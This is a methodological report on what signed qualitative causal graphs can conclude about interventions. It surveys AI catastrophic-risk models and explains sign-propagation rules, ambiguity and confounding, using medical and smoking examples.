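# What signed qualitative causal models of AI risk can and cannot conclude about interventions

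## Signed causal graphs and what people ask of them

A signed causal graph is a diagram of factors joined by arrows. Each arrow is marked to show whether raising the first factor increases the second, decreases it, or does either depending on circumstances. People draw such graphs when they have views about which factors affect which others, and in which direction, but no data to estimate how large the effects are. Research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is in that position because the outcomes it studies have never happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future.

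Readers want practical advice from these graphs. If an arrow marked "decreases" runs from AI governance to catastrophe, it may follow that more governance would make the world safer, but it doesn't follow that governance deserves money that would otherwise go elsewhere. Most of the theory needed to tell which conclusions follow from the signs already exists in work on qualitative probabilistic networks (a way of reasoning about uncertainty without numbers) and on the signed graphs that epidemiologists use.

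### Nodes, arrows and signs

The factors are the nodes of the graph. An arrow from one node to another means that the first is a direct cause of the second, so changing the first while holding the remaining nodes fixed would change the second. A missing arrow means that there is no direct effect. A path is a chain of arrows, and a directed acyclic graph is one in which no path leads back to its starting point. A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph in which each node also has numerical probabilities given its direct causes. A qualitative probabilistic network replaces those numbers with signs that have an exact probabilistic meaning.

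Neighbouring fields use much the same convention for signs. In fuzzy cognitive maps, which modellers usually build with domain experts, every arrow has a weight between −1 and 1. As *Interpretable Synthetic Medical Tabular Data Generation for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) explains, a positive weight means that an increase in the first factor increases the second, a negative weight means that it decreases the second, and zero means no causal relationship. A signed causal graph records the sign of each effect but not its size.

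An invented example with three nodes (governance of AI, concentrated ownership of AI, and catastrophe) is enough to show all the parts.

| Arrow | Sign | Strength | Reason a modeller might give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance → catastrophe | Decreases | Strong | Inspectors stop some dangerous systems before release |
| Governance → concentrated ownership | Increases | Medium | Small companies cannot afford to comply with the rules |
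| Concentrated ownership → catastrophe | Mixed | Weak | A few owners race each other less, but one owner's mistake or abuse reaches further |

A modeller labels an arrow "mixed" when the sign of its effect depends on circumstances, whereas a missing arrow means there is no direct effect. "Ambiguous", written "?", is instead the result of a calculation in which the signs do not determine the direction of the effect. A mixed arrow enters such a calculation as a "?", but a graph with no mixed arrows can also produce a "?".

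The third column contains strength labels. They are ordered, so "strong" ranks above "medium", but nobody can tell how large an effect either label covers unless the modeller has stated a cut-off (the effect size that separates one label from the next).

### What counts as more

We can only talk about raising a factor if its possible values have an order, and for many factors in AI risk someone has to choose that order. The choice is easy for a yes-or-no event, where happening ranks above not happening. It is harder for governance, because one country may have a strict law and three inspectors while another has a mild law and three hundred inspectors. If one modeller ranks countries by the text of their laws and another ranks them by enforcement, both could draw a "decreases" arrow from governance to catastrophe, but they would be making different claims.

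Concentrated ownership is a clearer example, because whether it has risen or fallen can depend on how it is measured. Suppose that six companies own all the computing power for advanced AI, one with 50 percent and the other five with 10 percent each. After some mergers and a break-up, three companies remain, with 35, 35 and 30 percent. Ownership is now less concentrated if measured by the largest owner's share, but more concentrated if measured by the number of owners. If a graph has an "increases" arrow from concentrated ownership to catastrophe, the same event lowers the risk under the first measure and raises it under the second, and nobody can tell from the arrow which measure applies.

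Reversing the order of a variable's values matters less, but it is easy to get wrong when two people merge their diagrams. Sienicki and Sienicki use a variable for the *weakness* of safeguards. Anyone who renames it "strength of safeguards" has to reverse the sign of every arrow into or out of it to keep the model's meaning the same.

An order also carries much less information than a scale. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that placing capability, autonomy and similar properties between 0 and 1 would give "a schematic normalization, not a shared empirical scale". They also define a gap as what AI systems can do minus what people can control, and concede that the subtraction has no numerical meaning until both quantities have common units. Signs require only a rule for telling which of two values of the same factor is higher, so they can be used without common units. This is part of their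 appeal for a subject like AI risk.

### Three questions about an intervention

An intervention is an action that sets or shifts a factor from outside, such as passing a law, as opposed to an observation that the law exists. People put at least three questions about interventions to a causal graph, and they do not always keep them apart:

- Does this intervention lower the risk?
- Which of two interventions lowers it more?
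- Is the intervention worth its cost?

Signs can at best settle the first question, and in the three-node example they do not settle even that. The direct arrow from governance to catastrophe indicates lower risk, but governance also affects ownership, and the arrow from ownership to catastrophe is mixed, so the total effect is ambiguous. If the modeller had marked that last arrow "decreases", both paths would lower the risk and the answer would be yes. If the modeller had marked it "increases", there would be a trade-off, meaning that the action affects the outcome through paths of opposite sign, and the answer would depend on which path is stronger.

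The second question always depends on the sizes of the effects, because two "decreases" arrows are compatible with one intervention halving the risk and the other reducing it by a millionth. To answer the third, the analyst needs the size of the reduction and a way to weigh it against money, delay or lost benefits.

Signs can still rule out some options. If two auditing schemes have the same effect on developers but one also publishes details that help attackers, that one is a dominated option. It is no better than the other whatever the unknown magnitudes are, so we can reject it without measuring the harm from the leak. We can sometimes answer the third question in the same way. If an action has a drawback and no path by which it lowers the risk, it is not worth taking as a safety measure, however small the drawback.

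### Graphs of AI risk since 2016

Explicit signs are surprisingly rare in this literature. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents an early and careful graph for the case of an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. It combines two standard tools, a fault tree and an influence diagram. A fault tree starts from the catastrophe and works down through the events that could produce it, with an AND gate where all of the lower events must occur and an OR gate where any one is enough. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions, and the paper uses its arrows to connect interventions, such as review boards for risky research, to events in the tree. Every variable is either true or false, and the arrows have no signs, strengths or numbers.

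Every line in the tree part in effect means "increases", because in a fault tree made only of AND and OR gates, an additional lower event can never prevent the catastrophe at the top. The arrows from the interventions come with no such guarantee. One intervention is confinement, meaning restrictions built into an AI's hardware or software, but Barrett and Baum note an argument that connecting an AI to the world could sometimes be safer. They also write that enhancing human abilities could reduce some of the risks and increase others. Creating a self-improving AI earlier might make its growth slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to design it safely. Signs would show these trade-offs, which appear in the text but not in the diagrams.

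Barrett and Baum nevertheless hold that their models, even without quantities, can serve as "communication tools and guides for actions". They make the fairly modest claim that the models help show what could happen, where the main uncertainties lie, which early events to watch for, and what types of intervention could help. They say that evaluating specific interventions, and so finding the most effective ones, would require putting actual numbers into the models.

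One of Barrett and Baum's diagrams shows why. It has four safety measures that developers could build in before an AI starts improving itself, joined by a gate labelled "AND/OR?" because Barrett and Baum did not know whether one working measure would be enough or whether all four would have to work. The sign is the same in both cases, since making a measure more reliable never increases the risk, but the size of the effect differs. Suppose that each measure fails one time in ten, independently of the others, and that an engineer makes one of them perfect. If one working measure is enough, the chance of failure drops by 0.0001. If all four are necessary, it drops by 0.0729, which is 729 times as much.

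Adding signs to this model afterwards raises another problem. Barrett and Baum say that their interventions can influence events other than those shown, so a missing arrow in their diagrams does not mean "no effect". Any conclusion that depends on having counted all the paths would be unreliable.

In 2020 Michael Aird drew a more general set of causal diagrams for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk. The main chain runs from developing dangerous information, through spreading it and using it, to a harmful event, the collapse of civilisation and finally existential catastrophe. Extra arrows mark shortcuts, such as a laboratory accident that does harm before anyone has deliberately used the research. Green arrows connect each type of intervention to the step it targets. The intervention is *intended* to make that step less likely or to improve how it happens,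 so a green arrow amounts to an assumed "decreases" sign, with no strength or number attached.

Aird's list of uses is more ambitious than Barrett and Baum's and includes prioritising interventions. For example, the diagrams might highlight the value of spreading resources over every step instead of a few. Aird's argument for this comes from earlier work on defence in depth. It assumes that each layer of defence has a decent chance of stopping a risk and that returns diminish as one layer gets more money. Both premises are about magnitudes, which the diagram does not include. Aird did not design the diagrams for feedback loops, quantitative estimates or cost-effectiveness, and would use a separate calculation tool for the last two.

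Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, asked how existing AI could make other dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics. Their graph runs from present-day AI, through its effects on matters such as relations between states and social media, to the dangers themselves. The colour of each arrow shows the kind of causal link, such as an AI arms race, surveillance, or the carbon emissions from training large models. The arrows are not labelled with strengths, numbers or signs, but nearly everything in the graph is there because it might add to risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately say little about the benefits of AI and do not try to assess the net effect, so the graph does not show whether AI raises existential risk overall.

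This paper is useful here because it tries to answer the second question, which it does by counting. Relations between states bear on five of the six sources of risk in the graph, while relations between states and citizens bear on only one, so the paper tentatively gives the former priority for research. It calls the comparison crude and any such deduction "speculative at best", since the answer depends on the magnitudes. That caution seems right, because one arrow can easily outweigh five, and the number of arrows depends partly on how finely the modeller has divided up the subject.

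*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) presents a flowchart for each of six risks, leading step by step from a hazard to concrete harms. In the biological one, a malicious actor uses an AI design tool to help make and release a pathogen. Chin assigns no probabilities or severities, and the arrows have no signs; each means only that one step leads to the next. The flowcharts are meant to show where scenario-specific measures could be applied, either upstream (limit what the design tool can do) or downstream (make a pandemic less likely or less severe). For the gradual loss of human control, Chin argues that acting upstream is difficult because the hazard, generally capable AI, is largely desirable. That argument depends on the benefits of capable AI, which the flowchart omits because it traces only harms.

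Several graphs and models from 2026 are more quantitative, but not all are. Sienicki and Sienicki write the risk from each pathway as an unspecified function of factors such as capability, access and weak safeguards, and they decline to calibrate anything. They are also wary of assigning signs. AI that speeds up AI research could make control harder, but it could also improve evaluation and defence, so they say its net effect "cannot be assumed in advance". In this report's terms, that is a trade-off, and a modeller who had to reduce it to a single arrow would probably mark it mixed.

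At the other end, Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* (2026) presents a tree of threat pathways. Users enter their own probabilities and see how sensitive the total is to their assumptions. Some models of cyberattacks are full Bayesian networks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes one in which every node is a probability distribution, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses others to estimate expected annual losses. Someone who trusts the inputs can compare these losses across interventions and against a budget.

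The *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, a 2026 project of the training programme AI Safety Camp, has both directions and numbers. It consists largely of feedback loops, so it is not an acyclic graph. For example, better AI speeds up AI research, while public anger at its harms leads to regulation that slows it down. Every variable runs from 0 to 1, and for AI capabilities 1 means full artificial general intelligence. The modellers put more weight on making the causal structure explicit than on the output, and they had not yet tested how far the output depends on the settings. A small companion model shows that the same arrows and signs can produce three different growth patterns. In it, a growing capacity widens a gap, and the gap feeds a limiter that holds the capacity back. If the gap feeds the limiter faster than the capacity accelerates, the capacity levels off. If the two rates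 are equal, it grows in a straight line, and if the limiter is slower, it grows exponentially.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on which methods, such as fault trees, Bayesian networks or influence diagrams, best suit which AI risks. They judge that the mostly qualitative work on catastrophic AI risk is difficult to use directly for prioritising safety measures or weighing trade-offs between policies. But they say that building a model is useful even before anyone fully quantifies it, because it exposes assumptions, gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks in the path to harm. Barrett and Baum made a similar point ten years earlier. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues for expressing uncertainty in ways other than a single probability of doom when there is little evidence.

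The AI Transition Model has the same form as the three-node example, with a sign and a strength word on each arrow and no numbers behind them. None of the graphs above quite has this form.

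## How signs combine along paths and why ambiguity spreads

An arrow in a signed causal graph gives the direction of one direct effect, but most questions about interventions concern factors that are several arrows apart. Answering them requires a rule for combining signs, and justifying that rule requires an exact definition of a plus. Wellman (1988), in *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty*, defined the signs and justified a rule for combining them in qualitative probabilistic networks. This doctoral thesis was about a medical planning program that had to discard bad treatment plans without knowing the probabilities, so its signs had to be exact enough to support proofs.

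### What a plus sign means

Informally, *a* has a positive influence on *b* if higher values of *a* make higher values of *b* more likely. Making this precise requires a rule for when one probability distribution is higher than another. Means and medians can rank two distributions differently, and the mean also depends on the scale, which is a problem for a factor such as governance that has an order but no unit. Wellman therefore uses first-order stochastic dominance. One distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, it gives at least as high a probability of exceeding that threshold.

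Write x for any combination of values of *b*'s other direct causes. Then *a* positively influences *b* if, for every pair of values a₁ > a₂, every threshold t and every x,

Pr(b > t | a₁, x) ≥ Pr(b > t | a₂, x).

A negative influence replaces ≥ with ≤, and a zero influence replaces it with =. A "?" places no constraint on the probabilities.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst AI incident in a given year is "none", "minor" or "severe" with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and that compulsory audits change these to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The chance of any incident falls from 0.50 to 0.40 and the chance of a severe one falls from 0.20 to 0.10, so the arrow from audits to severity can have a minus sign. Now suppose that the audits change the probabilities to 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05 instead. Neither a plus nor a minus sign would then be correct, even though we know every probability,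 because severe incidents become rarer while the chance of any incident rises from 0.50 to 0.60.

One distribution dominates another exactly when its mean is at least as high on every increasing scale. A definite sign therefore stays the same under any numbering of the severity levels that preserves their order.

For yes/no factors, where "yes" ranks above "no", there is only one threshold and the definition shrinks to

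Pr(b | a, x) ≥ Pr(b | not a, x) for every x.

The words "for every x" make the definition strict. Wellman considered a definition that would hold only on average, but rejected it because it would fail when we know something about the particular case. The requirement also makes a sign depend on the graph it appears in. If a modeller adds another direct cause of *b*, there are more combinations to check, and a plus that was correct before may no longer be correct. Because ≥ allows equality, a plus means "never lowers", which is compatible with no effect at all.

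Wellman proves that, among conditions that compare the distributions of *b* at two values of *a*, dominance is the weakest that agrees with the yes/no rule and lets signs combine along a chain. Wellman concedes that restricting the proof to such conditions somewhat weakens the result. Quadrant dependence, a weaker notion from statistics, also lets signs combine along chains, but it compares ranges of *a*, such as all doses below 5 milligrams and all doses below 10, while a doctor has to choose one dose. Wellman shows that dominance is both necessary and sufficient for signs in a chain to justify such a choice.

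### Multiplying along a chain

Take three yes/no factors in a chain a → b → c, with no other route from *a* to *c*. Since *a* matters to *c* only through *b*,

Pr(c | a) = Pr(c | b) × Pr(b | a) + Pr(c | not b) × [1 − Pr(b | a)].

The same equation holds with "not a" in place of *a*. Subtracting the second from the first gives

Pr(c | a) − Pr(c | not a) = [Pr(c | b) − Pr(c | not b)] × [Pr(b | a) − Pr(b | not a)].

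The left side is the effect of *a* on *c*, and each bracket on the right is the effect of one arrow, so the sign of the effect of *a* on *c* is the product of the two arrows' signs. Suppose inspections cut the chance that a company releases a dangerous system from 0.5 to 0.2, and a release raises the chance of an accident from 0.1 to 0.4. The effect of inspections on the chance of an accident is then 0.3 × (−0.3) = −0.09. Calculating that chance directly gives the same change, a drop from 0.25 to 0.16.

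If *b* and *c* have other causes that are unrelated to *a*, the equation holds for each combination of those causes' values. If every combination gives the same sign, any weighted average of them also has that sign. Wellman proves that signs multiply in the same way for factors with more than two values.

Each bracket in the equation lies between −1 and 1, so the effect of a chain is never larger than that of its weakest arrow. In a chain of ten arrows that each shift a probability by 0.5, the first factor shifts the last by only about 0.001. The chain still has a definite sign, so a reader who sees only signs cannot distinguish its effect from that of a single arrow.

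### Adding parallel paths

Now let *a* have a direct arrow to *c* as well. Write p for Pr(b | a) and q for Pr(b | not a). The total effect of *a* on *c* is then the sum of two parts:

- the direct part, p × (effect of *a* on *c* when *b* is true) + (1 − p) × (effect of *a* on *c* when *b* is false);
- the indirect part, (p − q) × [Pr(c | b, not a) − Pr(c | not b, not a)].

The direct part shows why Wellman requires the sign of an effect to be the same at every value of the other causes. It is an average of two effects with weights that depend on p, which is unknown without numbers. If the two effects have the same sign, the average has that sign whatever p is. If they have opposite signs, the average could be positive or negative. By the same reasoning, the sign of the total is known when its two parts have the same sign and ambiguous when they don't.

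Wellman's two tables cover every case. The first is for combining the signs of arrows in a chain, an operation written ⊗.

| ⊗ | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **−** | − | + | 0 | ? |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **?** | ? | ? | 0 | ? |

The second is for parallel paths between the same two factors, with the symbol ⊕.

| ⊕ | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | ? | + | ? |
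| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **0** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Wellman's main illustration is digitalis, a heart drug, for patients whose hearts beat too fast. The drug reduces electrical conduction in the heart, less conduction means a lower heart rate, and a lower rate is good for these patients. The signs along this path are −, + and −, and their product is +. But the drug also increases automaticity (the tendency of heart tissue to fire by itself), which raises the chance of ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance. The signs along that path are +, + and −, and their product is −. The net effect on the patient is therefore ambiguous (+ ⊕ − = ?). This answer is correct, since doctors know that the right dose involves a trade-off, but it isn't very helpful.

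### Propagating signs through a whole graph

With many nodes, someone has to apply the tables in a sensible order. Wellman's method removes one node at a time and updates the signs between the nodes that remain, until only the two of interest are left. Druzdzel and Henrion (1993), in *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, presented an algorithm that leaves the graph intact and finds the sign of the change at every node. It starts from a factor whose value someone has just observed:

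1. Give every node the sign 0, for no change.
2. Change the sign of the observed node to + if its value is "yes", or to − if it is "no".
3. For each neighbour, multiply the node's sign by the sign of the arrow between them, using the ⊗ table.
4. Add the product to the sign that the neighbour already has, using the ⊕ table.
5. If the neighbour's sign changes, repeat steps 3 and 4 from there, without returning to a node already on the same route.
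6. Stop when no sign changes any more.

When two arrows point into the same node, no influence passes through it from one cause to the other unless someone has observed that node or one of its effects.

*Context-specific Sign-propagation in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, by Renooij, van der Gaag and Parsons, illustrates the algorithm with a fictitious medical example. Antibiotics can cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, but they can also cause diarrhoea by disturbing the bacteria in the gut. When a doctor learns that a patient is taking antibiotics, the signs change as follows.

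| Step | Calculation | New sign |
|---|---|---|
| Observe antibiotics | 0 ⊕ + | Antibiotics: + |
| Antibiotics → typhoid | 0 ⊕ (+ ⊗ −) | Typhoid: − |
| Typhoid → diarrhoea | 0 ⊕ (− ⊗ +) | Diarrhoea: − |
| Antibiotics → disturbed bacteria | 0 ⊕ (+ ⊗ +) | Disturbed bacteria: + |
| Disturbed bacteria → diarrhoea | − ⊕ (+ ⊗ +) | Diarrhoea: ? |

The sign of a node can change at most twice, first from 0 to something else and then from + or − to "?". The algorithm must therefore stop, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of arrows. Exact calculation with probabilities can take far longer in a large network.

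Signs also travel against the arrows, because observing an effect is evidence about its causes. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (2013, first appeared in 1991), Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a stranger's house. He may be getting a cold, or he may be allergic to a cat. He sees small paw prints, which make a cat more likely and a cold less likely. Then he hears a small dog bark. The dog would explain the paw prints, so a cat becomes less likely, and so does an allergy. A cold then becomes more likely again, because something must explain the sneezing. Most participants reached these conclusions easily and hardly used numbers. The algorithm gives the same answer, because the path from barking to cold has two positive and two negative steps, which combine to a positive sign.

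Harry is reasoning from evidence, though, and making the dog bark would not give him a cold. To predict the effect of an intervention, we can propagate signs only in the direction of the arrows, and we must also assume that the arrows are causal.

A "?" can also result from the order in which observations are entered into the algorithm. In *Propagation of Multiple Observations in QPNs Revisited* (QPNs are qualitative probabilistic networks), Renooij, van der Gaag and Parsons give the example of a tumour in the oesophagus that is found to be long but not circular. In their graph, circular tumours tend to be longer, and longer tumours are more likely to have grown through the wall. If a doctor enters the length first, growth through the wall gets a +, and the shape then adds nothing because it is only a clue to the length. If the doctor enters the shape first, growth through the wall gets a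 −, the length then contributes a +, and the total is "?". The signs in the graph justify a +, and the improved algorithm in the paper returns it in either order.

Evaluating two policies separately and then adding up their signs can lead to a similar mistake. If one policy fixes the value of a factor, another policy that works only through that factor no longer has any effect.

### Why ambiguity spreads

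Combining "?" with any sign gives "?" in both tables, except that "?" combined with 0 in the chain table gives 0. This is because "?" stands for an effect that could be positive or negative and could have any size. Multiplying it by a positive or negative effect leaves both possibilities open. Adding a positive effect also leaves the sign unknown, because the unknown effect might be negative and larger. Multiplying by zero gives 0, but a zero amounts to a missing arrow, so it removes the path instead of settling its direction.

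An ambiguous result in the middle of a graph therefore passes to everything that depends on it. Liu and Wellman (2013), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, consider two factors W and Z with one positive and one negative path from W to Z. The effect of W on Z is ambiguous, and so is the effect of any cause of W on any consequence of Z. Definite signs elsewhere in the graph cannot resolve this ambiguity, but it only reaches effects that pass through the ambiguous part. In the antibiotics example, typhoid and disturbed bacteria keep their definite signs, and only diarrhoea and its consequences get a "?".

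The three-node example from the previous section has the same problem. The direct path from governance to catastrophe and the path through concentrated ownership combine as − ⊕ (+ ⊗ ?) = − ⊕ ? = ?. The modeller had labelled the mixed arrow "weak" and the direct arrow "strong", but these tables don't account for strength, so the weak arrow makes the result ambiguous just as a strong one would.

Adding detail to a graph makes ambiguity more likely. If any two paths between two factors have opposite signs, the combined effect is "?". If each path's sign were set by a separate coin toss, two paths would agree half the time and five would all agree one time in sixteen. The signs in an actual model are not random, and in a graph that traces only harms most paths will agree. Still, an extra path can turn a definite sign into a "?" but can never do the reverse. Including every side effect of a policy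 will therefore often make the graph more accurate but less useful for judging whether the policy helps.

### The flu shot

Liu and Wellman illustrate a trade-off with the decision whether to have a flu shot. The shot makes flu less likely and pain more likely, and both flu and pain reduce well-being. The path through flu is − ⊗ − = + and the path through pain is + ⊗ − = −, so the total effect on well-being is "?".

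Liu and Wellman give only the signs, but an example with invented numbers can show what the signs leave out. Suppose the shot cuts the chance of flu from 0.30 to 0.10 and raises the chance of pain from 0.05 to 0.60. Count pain as one unit of harm, and add the harms together if someone has both.

| | Without the shot | With the shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flu | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chance of pain | 0.05 | 0.60 |
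| Expected harm if flu is 10 times as bad as pain | 3.05 | 1.60 |
| Expected harm if flu is twice as bad as pain | 0.65 | 0.80 |

In the first case the shot roughly halves the expected harm, and in the second it does slightly more harm than good. The shot removes 0.20 cases of flu per person and adds 0.55 cases of pain, so it reduces expected harm only if flu is more than 2.75 times as bad as pain. The two cases have the same signs and probabilities and differ only in how bad flu is compared with pain. Someone has to judge that before we can say whether the shot does more good than harm.

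Stochastic dominance gives the same result. Suppose that, with or without the shot, flu and pain occur independently of each other. The shot then raises the chance of avoiding flu from 0.70 to 0.90 but lowers the chance of avoiding both flu and pain from 0.665 to 0.36. Well-being becomes more likely to reach one threshold and less likely to reach another, so neither distribution dominates, and which mean is higher depends on the scale. As Liu and Wellman note, this cannot happen if well-being is a yes/no factor. There is then only one probability to compare, so a model with all its numbers specified always gives a definite answer.

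### Two sources of ambiguity

Liu and Wellman point out that a "?" at the end of a calculation can mean two things. The effect may change direction with circumstances, or it may have a definite direction that could be calculated from the original numbers but not from the signs that replaced them.

The antibiotics example belongs to the second kind. Renooij and colleagues give made-up probabilities for it, which imply that the chance of diarrhoea is about 0.35 without antibiotics and 0.09 with them. The drug cuts the chance of typhoid from 0.35 to 0.01 but raises the chance of disturbed bacteria only from 0.45 to 0.50, so the benefit easily outweighs the side effect. The signs leave the net effect ambiguous because they don't show that one path is much stronger than the other.

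*Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs* (Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag, 2012) gives an example of an effect that really reverses, that of a training session on whether a person feels well afterwards. The probabilities, also fictitious, imply that training raises the chance of feeling well by about 0.15 for someone who is fit and lowers it by about 0.30 for someone who is not. In a group where 40 percent are fit, the chance of feeling well is 0.39 with training and 0.51 without it. The average effect is negative, but it would become positive if more than about 67 percent were fit. The only correct sign for this arrow is "?", because any other sign would require the effect to have the same direction for fit and unfit people.

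An effect can reverse even when every arrow has a definite sign, as in another example from Renooij and colleagues. Surgery can remove a tumour, which makes the patient more likely to survive the year, but it can also cause a lung complication, which makes survival less likely. Smoking increases the chance of the complication. With the paper's illustrative probabilities, surgery raises a non-smoker's chance of survival from 0.50 to 0.70. The same probabilities imply that it lowers a smoker's chance from 0.50 to about 0.24.

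Like the antibiotics graph, the surgery graph has one helpful path and one harmful path, and the algorithm returns "?" for both graphs. The signs alone can't show which kind of ambiguity is present, although the two kinds call for different next steps. A good trial of the antibiotics would settle the question for everyone to whom these probabilities apply. A trial of the surgery that enrolled only non-smokers would support an operation that shortens smokers' lives. The flu shot can be either kind, because its effect is definite for one person with settled views about flu and pain but reverses across people who weigh the two differently.

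### Signs that depend on circumstances

Researchers have proposed two ways to deal with reversals without putting numbers on every arrow. Neither helps with a case like the antibiotics, where there is no further circumstance to specify. Resolving such a case requires some information about the sizes of the influences, either numbers or a ranking of strong and weak ones. In the worst case, finding the answer is as hard as a full numerical calculation.

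Renooij and colleagues propose context-specific signs. The modeller gives an arrow one sign for each relevant circumstance and a default sign for when the circumstance is unknown. In the surgery example, non-smokers never get the lung complication, so the arrow from surgery to the complication is 0 for them and + by default. For a non-smoker the calculation becomes (+ ⊗ +) ⊕ (0 ⊗ −) = + ⊕ 0 = +, so surgery helps. The zero removes the harmful path before it is combined with the helpful one, and this is the only case in which the tables stop a conflict from spreading. For smokers the graph still gives "?", although the numerical result is clearly negative.

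The same device can split an arrow of mixed sign into cases with definite signs. When a tumour is in the lower two-thirds of the oesophagus, cancer that has spread to distant lymph nodes is more likely to have reached the neck than cancer that has spread only locally. When the tumour is in the upper third, the direction reverses because the lymph nodes in the neck are the local ones. A modeller can therefore replace the "?" on that arrow with a + for tumours in the lower two-thirds and a − for those in the upper third.

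A similar approach might work for the arrow from concentrated ownership to catastrophe. A modeller could mark it "decreases" where AI companies would otherwise race each other and "increases" where they would not. Both paths from governance would then lower the risk in the first case. This approach would be reliable only if governance did not affect whether companies race, because otherwise the intervention would change the condition that determines the sign of its own effect.

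Renooij and colleagues tested how often a "?" can be resolved by fixing the values of the other direct causes of the same variable. They took two medical networks that already had probabilities, derived the sign of each arrow from them, and then checked each arrow again for every combination of those values. In the ALARM network for monitoring patients, which has 37 variables, 20 of the 46 arrows had a "?". Those arrows covered 108 combinations, and the effect had a definite sign or was zero in 70 of them (65 percent). In the network for cancer of the oesophagus, 15 of the 59 arrows had a "?", and the effect became definite in only 11 of the 49 combinations (22 percent).

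The remaining question marks must come from variables with more than two values, because once every other cause is fixed, a yes/no factor can only raise, lower or not change the probability of another yes/no factor. The exercise also found many hidden zeros. In ALARM, the arrows with a plus covered 59 combinations, and the factor had no effect in 21 of them. These results suggest that context can recover a lot of information in some graphs and rather little in others. They do not show whether experts could supply the extra signs, because the researchers derived those signs from existing probabilities.

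Bolt and colleagues propose situational signs, which keep the "?" but add the direction of the effect in the present situation. In the training example, 40 percent of people are fit, so the average effect is negative and the arrow becomes ?(−). This sign can serve as a minus in the usual calculations as long as it remains valid.

To check whether the current sign still holds, the algorithm uses the synergy between training and fitness. The synergy is positive because being fit makes the effect of training more favourable. The algorithm multiplies the sign of the change in fitness by the sign of the synergy and adds the result to the current sign. If new information makes fitness less likely, the result is − ⊕ (− ⊗ +) = −, so the sign stays negative. If it makes fitness more likely, the result is ambiguous, − ⊕ (+ ⊗ +) = ?, because without numbers we cannot tell whether the chance of being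 fit has passed 0.67. If we learn for certain that a person is fit, the sign becomes positive.

Experts need to know less to supply a situational sign than a full set of probabilities, but they still have to judge sizes. To say that training currently does more harm than good, an expert has to believe that the losses of the unfit outweigh the gains of the fit in the group at hand. The sign also describes only an average, so it is a poor guide for any individual whose fitness we could check. And it can become wrong because of the action it is used to evaluate. One training session hardly changes anyone's fitness, but a year of training does, and the minus may then no longer be correct.

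## When a sign supports a claim about an intervention

The sign tables work for any network of probabilities, including one whose arrows only show which factors tend to occur together. In such a network, a plus between AI governance and safety could mean that laws prevent accidents, or that countries with few accidents tend to pass laws. We can predict what a new law would do only if the arrows represent causal effects and the signs and the law meet certain other conditions. Most of the theory comes from epidemiology, where researchers often have to judge a treatment using data on people who chose it themselves.

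### Observing a factor and setting it

*Qualitative evaluation of associations by the transitivity of the association signs* (Jiang, Ding and Geng, 2014) reproduces figures from an earlier study of 1,314 women, in which the smokers were less likely to have died than the non-smokers.

| Age | Smokers who had died | Non-smokers who had died |
|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 5 of 179 (2.8%) | 6 of 219 (2.7%) |
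| 35–54 | 41 of 239 (17.2%) | 19 of 199 (9.5%) |
| 55–64 | 51 of 115 (44.3%) | 40 of 121 (33.1%) |
| 65 and over | 42 of 49 (85.7%) | 165 of 193 (85.5%) |
| All ages | 139 of 582 (23.9%) | 230 of 732 (31.4%) |

(The 165 deaths among the oldest non-smokers follow from the total of 230.) Smokers had a higher death rate than non-smokers in every age group but a lower one overall, because only 8 percent of smokers were 65 or over, compared with 26 percent of non-smokers. Age was a common cause of smoking and death, since the older women were less likely to smoke and more likely to die.

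Learning that one of these women smoked was therefore a clue that she was young and likely to survive, but making her smoke would not have made her younger. To represent an intervention, we remove the arrows into the factor it sets and keep the arrows that leave it. Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020), in *Causal Diagrams*, explain that randomisation in an ideal trial also removes every arrow into the treatment, because chance alone decides who gets it. In an observational study those arrows remain, and the researcher has to adjust for the common causes of treatment and outcome.

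If age was the only common cause of smoking and death, we can estimate the death rate had all 1,314 women smoked by applying the smokers' death rate in each age group to every woman of that age. The estimate is about 30 percent, compared with about 26 percent if none had smoked. Smoking therefore raises the estimated death rate by nearly 5 percentage points, although the smokers' observed rate was more than 7 points lower than the nonsmokers'.

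Signs can show which way a common cause distorts a comparison, even if nobody has measured that cause. We multiply the signs of its effects on the two factors. Age had a negative effect on smoking and a positive effect on death, so the product is negative and the observed difference is lower than the real effect. The smokers were younger than the women as a whole, so their death rate of 24 percent was below the 30 percent we would expect if everyone smoked. The non-smokers were older, so their death rate of 31 percent was above the 26 percent we would expect if nobody smoked. A researcher who knew these two signs but had no record of the women's ages could have concluded that the data made smoking look safer than it was.

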